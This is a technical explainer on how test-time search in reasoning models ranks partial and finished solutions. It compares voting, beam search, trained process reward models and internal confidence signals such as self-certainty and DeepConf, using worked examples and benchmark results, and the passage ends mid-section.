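# When test-time search in reasoning models needs an external value model

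## Searching over partial solutions and why the search needs a score

Test-time search methods aim to get better answers from a language model by using more computation when it answers a question, without retraining it. The model writes several complete or partial solutions, and a selection rule determines which partial solutions to continue and which final answer to return. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the process as search over partial reasoning states. The selection rule needs a score to rank the candidates. That score can come from the model's own output probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation, or from a second network trained to predict which partial solutions will end well. The second network requires labelled data to train and computation to run, so it is useful to know when a search can work without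 one.

A language model writes one token, a word or a fragment of one, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model writes out its working this way before it answers. Researchers call the model that writes the working the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines the policy as a map from the problem and the steps so far to a next step. A step is the chunk of reasoning that the search treats as a unit. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a line of text or a fixed number of tokens. A partial solution is the problem plus the steps written so far.

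One problem given to human labellers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. A policy might write "call the numerator x", then "the denominator is 3x − 7", then "x/(3x − 7) = 2/5". At that point it has a partial solution but has not yet reached the answer, 14. Because the policy draws its tokens at random, a second run from the same point may go differently, and all test-time search uses that variation.

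### Spending samples on whole solutions

The simplest way to use extra computation is repeated sampling, which draws many complete solutions independently. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each try, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the policy solves 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of at least one correct solution in 100 samples.

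Generating a correct solution helps only if something can then select it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both steps using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any selection method the paper tested was from 40.50% to 41.41%. For more than half the problems, the samples included a correct solution that none of these methods selected. This gap closes when software can check each candidate. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one sample and 56% with 250.

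Where no such checker exists, three selection rules are standard.

Best-of-N draws N complete solutions, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. The choice depends entirely on the scorer, which is usually a trained model.

Majority voting returns the final answer that the most solutions agree on. It needs no trained scorer, only answers that a program can match. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 solutions per question from Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on correct solutions agreeing with each other while errors scatter, and it fails when errors do not scatter. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that voting can go wrong on problems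 where the policy is more likely to produce an incorrect answer than the correct one.

Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose three solutions to the fraction problem end in 7, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two end in 14, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. A plain majority vote returns 7, but a weighted vote returns 14 because its total is 1.4, compared with 0.7 for 7. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per GSM8K problem from a 70-billion-parameter model and found that weighted voting cut the final-answer error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the single top-scored solution.

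Weighting votes helps only if the weights distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, though. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM-540B assigned to the solution, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the unweighted vote. The model had assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

### Selecting before the solutions are finished

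All of these rules wait until every solution is complete. Step-level beam search intervenes earlier. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, give a version with two settings, N and M. With N = 16 and M = 4 it runs as follows:

1. Sample 16 candidate first steps from the policy.
2. Score each resulting partial solution.
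3. Keep the best N/M, here four, and discard the rest.
4. Sample M next steps, here four, from each survivor, which restores the total to 16.
5. Repeat from the scoring stage until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit of 40 rounds, then choose among the finished answers by weighted vote.

Beam search concentrates samples on promising partial solutions instead of spreading them evenly over good and bad ones. But it can't recover a partial solution it has discarded, so a scoring error at the second line can remove the only route to the answer. In best-of-N, a scoring error affects only the final choice. In Snell and colleagues' tests on MATH with PaLM 2-S*, beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell below it at larger ones. They attributed the weaker results to the search exploiting errors in the scores. Other algorithms, such as Monte Carlo tree search, allocate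 samples differently but also have to rank partial solutions.

### What the score should estimate

The quantity that a search would like to rank by is the value of a partial solution s:

V(s) = P(correct final answer | the policy continues from s)

One can directly estimate the probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer by sampling full continuations, called rollouts, and counting how many end correctly. If 12 of 20 rollouts do, the estimate is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.11. Doing this for every candidate at every round would require many times more compute, so practical searches use a substitute that requires less.

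Value belongs to a partial solution and a policy together. A stronger model may finish easily from a point where a weaker one is nearly lost, and the same text then has two different values. Value also obeys a simple identity. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy writes a as its next step, then

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · V(s followed by a),

where the sum runs over all possible next steps. In words, the value now is the average of the values one step later. It follows that branching does nothing by itself for the quality of the average candidate. A search that samples four next steps and keeps one at random is, on average, exactly where it was. Any improvement has to come from keeping steps whose value is above the average, and this is why the search needs a score at all.

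Three other quantities are easy to confuse with value.

The value of a partial solution is different from the correctness of its latest step. Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct final answer. In the fraction problem, the line "so x is not zero" is true but gets the policy no nearer to an answer. A valid step can also commit the policy to a method that it cannot carry through. Conversely, the policy can still reach a correct answer after a wrong step. Suppose it expands the brackets wrongly, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and gets x = 7. If it then substitutes 7 back into the fraction, it finds 7/14, which is not 2/5, and it may redo the algebra. The value after the false line is therefore low but not zero, and how low depends on how often the policy checks its work. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, between the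 value of a whole trace and the immediate reward for one action.

A search can score a step by the policy's confidence in it, which Huang and colleagues compute as the average log-probability of the tokens in the partial solution. This measures how predictable the text is to the policy that wrote it and doesn't use the correct answer. A line can score low because there are many equally good ways to word it. Confidence may still track value in practice, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

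A unit test or proof checker judges a finished answer, while value is a forecast made from a partial one. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a software library for test-time methods, similarly separates strategies that score during generation from those that score afterwards. A perfect final checker is enough to select among the answers produced by repeated sampling. But beam search can't use it to choose which four of sixteen opening lines to keep, unless the search runs rollouts to complete them.

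### Where the scoring of steps came from

The first scorers judged whole solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled another 100 solutions and returned the one that the verifier ranked highest. On GSM8K this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier made a prediction after every token, and they noted that it could be viewed as a value function, although they used it to rank complete solutions. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as they sampled more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell, a weakness the method still has. They took this as a sign that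 a large enough sample includes wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly.

Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, followed a year later. Uesato and colleagues trained one scorer on final-answer labels and another on human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. The two did about equally well at choosing among finished GSM8K solutions, with final-answer error rates of 14.8% and 14.1%. In early trials, letting a scorer choose after each step instead of at the end raised errors by one to two points. Lightman and colleagues got a much clearer result in 2023 on the harder MATH problems, using models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and 800,000 human step labels. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, their step-trained scorer picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, which beat both majority voting and a scorer trained on final-answer labels.

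Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. The product estimates the chance that the work so far contains no mistake, not V(s). Snell and colleagues trained their scorer on the results of rollouts, so its step scores do estimate V(s). Both kinds of scorer are called process reward models (PRMs). According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used PRMs mainly to re-rank finished solutions and later built them into the search itself.

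### Two partial solutions and two scores

A hypothetical search can keep only one of two partial solutions, A and B. The policy gave A's tokens an average probability of 0.9, but only 20% of continuations from A reach the correct answer. B's tokens have an average probability of 0.5, and 60% of its continuations are correct. Ranking by average token probability would therefore keep A, even though B is more likely to lead to the correct answer. This could happen if A starts from a misreading of the question and continues with routine arithmetic, while B uses a less common approach that works.

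| Rule for keeping one | Keeps | One continuation is correct | At least one of four is correct | At least three of five are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean token probability | A | 20% | 59% | 6% |
| Coin toss | A or B | 40% | 78% | 37% |
| Highest value | B | 60% | 97% | 68% |

Ranking by confidence does worse here than choosing between A and B at random. The fourth column shows coverage, where more samples partly make up for choosing A because it occasionally yields a correct solution. The last column shows the chance that a correct answer wins an outright majority of five votes, and extra samples from A lower that chance. If A's wrong continuations agree on an answer, a larger vote makes that answer more likely to win. Drawing two continuations from each of A and B, instead of choosing between them, would give a 90% chance of at least one correct solution among the four.

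The numbers were chosen so that the two scores disagree. For many real pairs, both scores will pick the same candidate, and then the one that takes less compute is good enough. A trained scorer also doesn't have to be accurate to help. If it gave A 0.35 and B 0.45, both scores would be far off, but the search would still keep B because only the order matters. The scorer's errors start to matter when they reverse the order. This becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows, because the top candidate in a long list of noisy scores tends to be one whose score is too high. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses this overestimation in beam search.

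### Where to branch and what to keep

Each round of a search involves two decisions: how many next steps to sample from each surviving partial solution, and which of the resulting candidates to keep. Ordinary beam search fixes the first decision in advance by sampling M next steps from every survivor, however routine the next step is.

Sampling many next steps from each partial solution can waste a lot of computation, because the samples may be nearly the same. Huang and colleagues ran beam search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, sampling 20 next steps at a time, and compared continuations of the same partial solution. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that the two texts' embeddings point in the same direction. Their method therefore uses the spread among the sampled steps to set how many to pursue, and a separate value score to choose which ones. *Chain-in-Tree*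 (2025) also estimates whether branching is needed at each point, and where the estimated need is low, the policy continues with a single next step.

Deciding how many next steps to sample requires different information from deciding which partial solutions to keep. If the policy would write almost the same next line every time, one sample is enough. But the policy may be doing routine arithmetic on either the right track or the wrong one, and the similarity of the samples doesn't show which. Only a partial solution on the right track should be kept.

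The value of a partial solution is the average value of the next steps the policy might sample, so it doesn't show how much those steps differ. Take B again, with a value of 0.6. If every possible next step also has a value of 0.6, choosing among four of them gains nothing, even with a perfect scorer. If half of the next steps have a value of 0.9 and half have a value of 0.3, four samples will include a good one 94% of the time, and a perfect scorer raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 86%. B's value alone therefore can't determine how many next steps to sample, because the gain depends on how much they differ in value. The policy's uncertainty is only a rough guide to that difference, since it may be spreading probability over several wordings of the same step. Still, the low token probability that would count against B in a ranking may be a good reason to sample more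 continuations from it.

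## How a model's own uncertainty is measured and used

Scoring a partial solution takes the least extra compute when the score comes from token probabilities, which the policy already computes. An internal signal is any score computed from the policy's own probabilities or samples, without training on labels that mark answers right or wrong. Some of these signals measure uncertainty about the next token, others about the next step or the final answer. They also differ widely in how much compute and what access to the model they require.

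### Scores read from the token probabilities

Token entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are at one position. If P_i(j) is the probability of token j at position i, then

H_i = −Σ_j P_i(j) log P_i(j).

Entropy measures the policy's uncertainty about the next token before sampling it. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. An exact calculation requires the whole distribution, but the few most likely tokens often give a good approximation.

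Length-normalised log-probability looks only at the tokens that the policy actually drew. For n tokens y_1 to y_n that follow a text x, it is

(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1)).

Without the division by n, the sum would be the log-probability of the whole stretch, and long steps would score badly just for being long. Perplexity, a common alternative, is the exponential of minus this average, so it ranks candidates in the same order. The average over a step measures only the model's doubt about the step's exact wording. It needs one number per token, which is less than any other score built from token probabilities needs.

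A short invented example shows how a wrong line can score well. Take the wrong line from the fraction problem, 5x = 6x − 7, which should read 5x = 6x − 14, and suppose that at each position the policy was choosing between just two tokens. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Token drawn | Probability | Log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.325 |
| = | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.056 |
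| 6x | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.199 |
| − | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.098 |
| 7 | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.673 |
| Average | 0.87 (geometric) | −0.140 | 0.270 |

The average log-probability of −0.140 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.87, so the false line looks fluent. If the policy had drawn the correct "14" at the last position (probability 0.40), the average would have been −0.221, or a typical probability of 0.80. Ranking by log-probability therefore places the wrong line above the right one. Entropy gives the two lines identical scores because it depends on the distribution at each position, not on which token the policy drew. It jumps to 0.673 at the position of the mistake, but averaging over the line hides most of that jump. In a real solution, the same jump may be among thousands of routine tokens.

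Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a third score. Self-certainty measures how far each distribution lies from a uniform one over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ_i Σ_j log(V · p(j | x, y_1 … y_(i−1))).

The inner part of the self-certainty formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Entropy weights the logarithm of each token's probability by that probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little. Self-certainty weights all V tokens in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mainly on how little probability the policy gives to the tokens it doesn't favour. Computing it exactly requires the probability of every token. Like entropy, it describes the model's next-token prediction, averaged over a stretch of text.

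Kang and colleagues also give a reason why self-certainty might track correctness. Training raises the probability of desired tokens, and they prove that a small training step towards a token y raises self-certainty at that position exactly when p(y) is larger than the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities. This always holds if y is already the single most probable token and its probability is below 1, but it can fail otherwise. At the last position of the invented line, the sum of squares is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so a training step towards the correct "14", which has probability 0.40, would at first lower self-certainty.

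### Scores from more samples or another prompt

Agreement among sampled answers measures a model's uncertainty about the final answer. If N solutions end in the answers a_1 to a_N, the agreement on an answer a is the share of them that equal a. Measuring it requires only the model's text and a way to match answers, but the model must generate N full solutions, which majority voting already does. To score a partial solution this way, a search has to run rollouts from it. Even then, high agreement doesn't mean the partial solution has high value, since all the rollouts may reach the same wrong answer.

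A variant that uses less compute reuses most of each solution. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) cuts each finished solution after 75% of its tokens, has the policy rewrite the rest, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced correct answers 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. The paper uses this difference in a weighted vote, where a reproduced answer counts for more than one that appears only once.

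This can select a correct answer even when it is in the minority. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the policy gives the correct one with probability π, and a second try repeats a correct answer at rate r_C and a wrong one at rate r_W. When the second try gives a different answer, both answers receive the same weight and cancel. With enough samples, the correct answer then wins if π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W, or equivalently if π > r_W / (r_C + r_W). With the two rates given above, this threshold is about 25%, whereas a plain vote needs π to be above 50%. The rates are averages over many problems, so the threshold may differ for any single problem.

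The policy can also estimate whether its own answers are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then evaluate the probability that it was true, a score known as P(True). Letting the model see several of its own samples first improved the estimate. P(True) is read from the probability of a single token, but it requires another pass through the model. Asking the model to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 doesn't require access to token probabilities.

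Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, moved self-grading into the middle of a solution. After each candidate step, they showed the same model the question and the work so far and posed a multiple-choice question on whether the step was correct. The grade C(s_t) for step s_t was the probability of the option "correct". Their beam search then ranked partial solutions by

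Π_t P(s_t)^λ · C(s_t)^(1−λ),

where P(s_t) is the probability of the step's text and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the text probability counts against the grade. Of all the internal signals this is the only one that directly concerns whether a step is right, although the grader may share the policy's misconceptions.

In the main test by Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex model wrote its reasoning as short programs. On GSM8K, guided search raised the accuracy of a single solution from 72.0% to 80.2%. It also raised token use from about 300 to 27,700 per question, partly because the search sampled 16 candidates for each step. Majority voting over the same kind of program reached 80.4% with 7,400 tokens, so the grading had no advantage over plain voting in that configuration. With Llama-2 13B and two candidates per step, guided search did better than voting, reaching 46.1% on GSM8K with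 12,600 tokens, against 41.8% with 13,900. On commonsense questions, the method scored below its baseline at comparable budgets. It also required some human labour for each task, because Xie and colleagues wrote example gradings by hand for the prompt, drawing on model outputs for training problems.

| Signal | Doubt about | Access needed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Next word | Probabilities of all or the most likely tokens | Almost none |
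| Length-normalised log-probability | Wording of the step | Probability of each drawn token | Almost none |
| Self-certainty | Next word, averaged | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | Almost none |
| Agreement among answers | Final answer | Text only | Many full solutions |
| Regenerating the ending | Final answer, given most of a solution | Text, and the ability to continue from a cut | Roughly the last quarter of each solution again |
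| Self-grading | Correctness of a step or answer | Probability of one token, or text only | Another pass over the work for each grade |

### Choosing a finished solution by self-certainty

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty as the scorer in best-of-N selection, with up to 64 solutions per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first compared it with perplexity, entropy and two other measures of how peaked a distribution is, using LiveBench-Math. This benchmark was released after the model, so its questions were unlikely to be in the training data. Accuracy kept improving up to 64 samples only with self-certainty, while with the other measures it levelled off or declined after 16.

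Length accounts for part of this difference. The other measures tended to give longer responses higher confidence, while self-certainty hardly changed with length. Perplexity also favoured responses that contained no answer, many of which had become repetitive. Repetition is easy to predict, so it gets a good perplexity score.

The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks, one of which, CRUXEval-O, consists of predicting what a short Python program will output.

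| Selection rule | LiveBench-Math, N = 32 | GSM8K, N = 64 | MATH, N = 64 | CRUXEval-O, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.32 | 87.81 | 51.96 | 45.10 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Majority vote | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Vote weighted by rank, p = 1.2 | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

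Self-certainty outperformed perplexity on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but did worse than a plain majority vote on each of them, by almost seven points on MATH. Selecting only the most confident of the 64 solutions ignores the information in the other 63.

The last row combines majority voting with self-certainty. Kang and colleagues rank the N solutions by self-certainty and give the solution at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. Setting p to zero gives a plain majority vote, and a very large p selects the top-ranked solution. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct answer is $64. The most self-certain of six solutions wrongly compounds the discount from glass to glass and gets $12.50. The next two get $64, and the three least certain get $50. Both a plain vote, which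 gives $50, and the most self-certain solution are therefore wrong. With p = 1, the ranked vote gives $64 a total of 5 + 4 = 9, against 6 for each of the wrong answers.

Ranks are useful because the raw scores are close together. Self-certainty in this example runs from 15.87 to 17.13, so a vote weighted by raw score would count the most confident solution only 8% more than the least confident. On MATH with 64 samples, adding up raw scores gave 63.51%, barely different from the plain vote's 63.40%. Ranking raised this to 64.10%. However, the best p depends on the number of samples, the model and the task. Kang and colleagues recommend tuning it on a few hundred questions, so the method still needs a little labelled data.

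Self-certainty is more useful where majority voting can't be used. Voting doesn't work for generated code because two correct programs rarely have identical text. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, picking the most self-certain of 64 programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 21.90%, compared with 19.12% for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the figures were 55.43% and 52.12%. Prompting the model to choose the most consistent of eight candidates did slightly worse than self-certainty with the larger model and just worse than greedy decoding with the smaller one.

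One of their examples is closer to what a search needs because it scores two continuations of the same partial solution. In solving x² − 12x + 16 = 0, one continuation wrongly factored the equation as (x − 4)(x − 4), and the other applied the quadratic formula correctly. Average self-certainty was 14.49 for the wrong continuation and 17.02 for the right one, whereas perplexity slightly favoured the wrong one. This is a single chosen case, but it shows that an early mistake can lower the policy's confidence in the lines that follow.

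### DeepConf: filtering, voting and stopping early

An average over a long solution can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a method around that observation, which they call DeepConf. In its offline form, which works on finished solutions, it runs as follows:

1. Sample a set of complete solutions, 512 per problem in the main experiments.
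2. At each position i, compute the token confidence C_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j), where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. Their implementation reads the top 20.
3. Average the token confidence over a sliding window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. This is the group confidence.
4. Reduce each solution to one score. The options include the lowest group confidence anywhere in it, the mean of the lowest 10% of groups, and the tail confidence, which is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens.
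5. Keep only the highest-scoring 10% of solutions, or in a cautious setting 90%.
6. Hold a vote among the survivors, in which each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score.

Token confidence rises as the policy becomes more certain, even though a minus sign in front of log-probabilities usually signals uncertainty, because most of the 20 tokens then have very low probabilities. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the rest equally, the confidence is about 7.2. If all 20 are equally likely at 0.05, it is 3.0. DeepConf's score is thus similar to self-certainty but needs only 20 probabilities per position instead of those for the full vocabulary.

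To test the method, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 solutions per problem, drew 512 of them at random for each run, and averaged the results over 64 runs. The benchmarks in the table are the 2025 editions of AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and HMMT, a university-run tournament. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. Figures in the table are accuracy in percent, and the last two columns use tail confidence.

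| Model and benchmark | One solution | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no filter | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting the votes barely changes accuracy, for the same reason as with self-certainty. Nearly all of the effect comes from the filter, which can raise or lower accuracy. Across 23 model-benchmark pairs, average accuracy was 83.0% with a plain vote, 83.2% with the tail-weighted vote, and 84.5% with the tail-weighted vote and the 10% filter.

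In the best-known result, GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.9% on AIME 2025, against 97.0% for plain majority voting. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem, and a single solution was already right 91.8% of the time. The choice of score also mattered, since the other scoring rules gave between 97.4% and 99.4% with the same 10% filter. DeepSeek-8B's 14-point gain on HMMT is stronger evidence that confidence can pick out good solutions, because voting had left far more room for improvement there.

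Filtering by the lowest group confidence also had mixed results. Keeping the top 10% beat the best plain-voting result in 12 of 20 settings, by up to 9.4 points, and fell short in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the most confident solutions share a wrong answer. Keeping 90% was safer but made little difference, with changes between −0.2 and +0.7 points.

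DeepConf's online form saves computation by stopping low-confidence solutions while the policy is still generating them. For each problem, the policy first completes 16 solutions. In the aggressive setting, the cut-off is the lowest group confidence that would put a solution in the top 10% of those 16. The program then stops any later solution as soon as its average confidence over the current window falls below the cut-off. It stops sampling once the leading answer has 95% of the weighted vote or it reaches 512 solutions.

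With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut the number of generated tokens by 84.7%, from 323 million to 49 million. Accuracy in that run was 97.9%, against 97.1% for plain voting. The 99.9% accuracy figure came from a different procedure.

The confidence score accounts for only part of the saving. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, ending weak solutions early cut the total from 355 million tokens to 151 million, and stopping at consensus then cut it to 78 million. With Qwen3-32B, the same two steps cut the total from 200 million to 140 million and then to 66 million. The plain vote in these comparisons always drew all 512 solutions, although it too could have stopped once the answers agreed.

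### Why whole solutions are easier to score

DeepConf filters and votes over whole solutions, which is easier than ranking unfinished ones. Tail confidence, one of its most reliable scores, can't be computed until a solution is complete. When Fu and colleagues scored solutions by their first 10% of tokens, average accuracy with the 10% filter was 81.9%, below the 83.0% of a plain vote. They explain that solutions open mostly by restating the problem and exploring plans, and that these openings differ little between solutions that succeed and those that fail. Beam search has to start discarding partial solutions during this opening stretch.

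Mistakes also do less harm in voting than in beam search, which can't undo them. If DeepConf wrongly ends a good solution, it loses one vote among many, and the next sample starts again from the question. The online form of DeepConf checks unfinished solutions, but only against a fixed cut-off, so it doesn't have to choose which of several continuations should get the remaining budget.

Confidence scores help less with smaller samples, even on the easier task of improving a majority vote. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied DeepConf-style scores to 128 solutions per question instead of 512. The scores barely changed the voting results, and keeping only the top 10% of solutions did worse because it left about 13 in the vote instead of 51.

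Iwase and colleagues tested the signals on five open-weight reasoning models and four benchmarks. They measured how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one to the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, DeepConf's tail confidence reached 0.70 on AIME 2025, consistent with its good results there, and 0.57 on FrontierScience-Olympiad. For Mistral's Ministral3-14B, it was between 0.35 and 0.42 on all four benchmarks, so wrong solutions tended to score higher than correct ones. Regenerating the ending scored best in 15 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, mostly at around 0.7. Weighting votes by this score matched the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those used for regeneration.

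This measure is a better guide than calibration to whether a score will help a search. A score is well calibrated if solutions with a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time, but a search only has to rank the candidates for one problem correctly. Iwase and colleagues cite earlier data in which the best-calibrated confidence score improved voting the least. Raw confidence also varies with difficulty and between models. Kang and colleagues found that average self-certainty falls as MATH problems get harder, for right and wrong answers alike, and *CoRefine* (2026) reports that confidence thresholds tuned by hand for one model failed on another. DeepConf avoids both issues by setting a new cut-off for each problem from the policy's first 16 solutions.

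### The case for internal signals

One practical advantage of internal signals such as entropy, log-probability and self-certainty is that they don't require a separate reward model. Kang and colleagues note that reward models often need about as many parameters as the policy they score. Such a model takes up memory, has to process every candidate, and may need retraining when the policy changes. Fu and colleagues added early stopping to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, by changing two files.

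Internal signals also don't depend on a labelled domain. A trained scorer may become unreliable on problems unlike its training data, but the formula for self-certainty is the same for a geometry problem, a Python function or a question in a field where nobody has collected labels. The formula has no learned weights, so it doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. Whether the policy's probabilities separate good work from bad still varies with the model and the task, as the results for Ministral3-14B show. Each new setting therefore requires a test on some problems with known answers, which takes far fewer labels than training a scorer.

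The savings apply fully only to scores read from token probabilities. Self-grading adds a pass through a model as large as the policy for every candidate step, which can take as much compute as running an external value model of that size. Measuring agreement requires generating extra samples unless they already exist. Access to the model can limit the choice of method more than compute does. DeepConf needs the probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each position, and its online form also requires the ability to interrupt generation. If a provider returns only text, users can still measure agreement, ask the model to state its confidence in words, or, if the provider lets them continue from a truncated solution, regenerate the ending.

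## Why a confident step can be a wrong step

Internal signals measure the policy's confidence, but a search needs an estimate of how likely the policy is to reach the correct answer. A single step can raise the policy's confidence while lowering its chance of reaching that answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) describes when confidence and the chance of a correct answer rise or fall together. It studies uncertainty about the final answer, which is closer to what a search needs than uncertainty about the next token.

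### Certainty and progress

The policy could finish any partial solution in many ways, and together these continuations give a probability for each possible final answer. The answer entropy H is the entropy of that distribution. Adding a step changes two quantities:

- The entropy reduction is δ = H(before) − H(after). It is positive when the policy becomes more certain of its answer, whichever answer that is.
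- The true-answer gain is Δ* = log [p*(after) / p*(before)], where p* is the probability of a correct answer. It is positive when a correct answer becomes more likely.

Since p* is the value of the partial solution, the true-answer gain is the change in the logarithm of that value. A search should keep steps with a large gain, but computing the gain requires the correct answer. Without it, the search can estimate only the entropy reduction.

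Take an invented problem with three possible answers and a step that misreads the question:

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the first wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the second wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Answer entropy, in nats | 1.09 | 0.52 |

The step lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.10, so the true-answer gain is log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39. It still looks like good progress when judged by entropy, which falls by more than half. A majority vote over many rollouts would have returned the correct answer before the step but would return the first wrong answer after it.

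Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a step can reduce entropy and still lower the log-probability of the correct answer on average. In their proof, a problem has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, and the next token is one of two equally likely ones. The first token raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and the second lowers it to 0.1. Both tokens reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33, but the average gain in the correct answer's log-probability is ½ log(0.9/0.5) + ½ log(0.1/0.5) = −0.51.

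The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption rules such cases out. It requires that, at every step number k where the entropy can fall,

E[Δ* | δ > 0] ≥ ε_k > 0,

where the average runs over problems and over the partial solutions that the model itself writes. In words, when a step makes the model more certain, the correct answer becomes more likely on average. Individual steps may still go wrong, and the assumption places no condition on steps that leave the entropy unchanged or raise it.

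This condition is demanding because the current value equals the average value one step later. Since the logarithm is concave, the average gain over all the steps the policy might write next is at most zero. The assumption can therefore hold only if gains occur mostly in steps that lower the entropy and losses mostly in the others. Another invented example, with two possible answers and two equally likely next steps in each case, shows when that happens.

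| Value now | Value after the step | Answer entropy | True-answer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | falls from 0.61 to 0.33 | +0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | rises from 0.61 to 0.69 | −0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | falls from 0.61 to 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | rises from 0.61 to 0.69 | +0.51 |

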